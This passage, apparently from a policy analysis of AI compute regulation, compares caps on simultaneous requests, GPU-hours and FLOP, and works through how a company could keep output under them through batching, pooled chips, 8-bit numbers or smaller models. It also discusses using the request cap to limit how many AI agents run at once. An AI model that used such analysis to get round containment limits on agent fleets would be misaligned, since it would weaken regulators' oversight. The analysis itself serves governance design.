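| 400 requests, 624 GPU-hours a day | 2 | 200 | 50 | 20,000 | 50% |

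If the regulator limits only simultaneous requests, the company doubles its chips to process each request faster and loses no output. If the regulator also freezes GPU-hours at their original level, the company can't speed up requests as much and loses a quarter of its output. If the regulator only halves GPU-hours, the company puts more requests in each batch, which uses the chips more efficiently and preserves 60 percent of its output. Adding a limit of 400 requests prevents those larger batches, and smaller, faster batches use too many GPU-hours to make up the loss, so the two limits together cut output by half.

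The company can recover some of the lost output by joining its 26 chips into one group. If the chips could exchange data instantly, each of the 400 requests would get 60 tokens a second, and output would return to 60 percent.

Switching to 8-bit numbers helps much more, because it halves the data that each group has to fetch. The 400 requests then get 100 tokens a second each, and if the model still works as well, the company regains its original output within both limits. A third limit, on FLOP, would prevent the company from regaining its output this way. But an equally capable model with half the parameters and histories half as large would satisfy all three limits at full output. Combining limits blocks changes that save one quantity by using more of another, but it does little against changes that save all of them.

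For research, the limit of 400 requests may add nothing. With λ = 0.5 and 624 GPU-hours, and leaving out tool time, the company would do best with only 200 requests at 75 tokens a second, which would produce 75 percent of its original research output. Combining the limit with a freeze on GPU-hours would restrict research even less, since 400 requests at 75 tokens a second produce about 6 percent more research than the original fleet.

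Combining the two limits is more useful for containing a group of agents. At the highest speeds on sale, about 1,900 agents could share 400 request slots. A fleet of 26 H100s can't reach those speeds, and at 50 tokens a second the slots serve about 500 agents. The limit on GPU-hours therefore makes the limit on requests a better measure of how many agents are active, at least until the company gets faster chips.

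For each extra limit, the regulator needs another definition, another set of records and people who can audit them, and the company has another boundary to dispute. Safety monitors and customer services also use requests, so a tight second limit on requests could stop harmless work that fits within the GPU-hour limit. For pacing, these drawbacks seem large compared with the benefit, since the second limit would lower the output of separate tasks from 60 percent to 50 percent and leave research unaffected. A regulator could instead limit only GPU-hours and require the company to log its requests. The logs would help auditors check the GPU-hours without restricting how the company arranges its batches.
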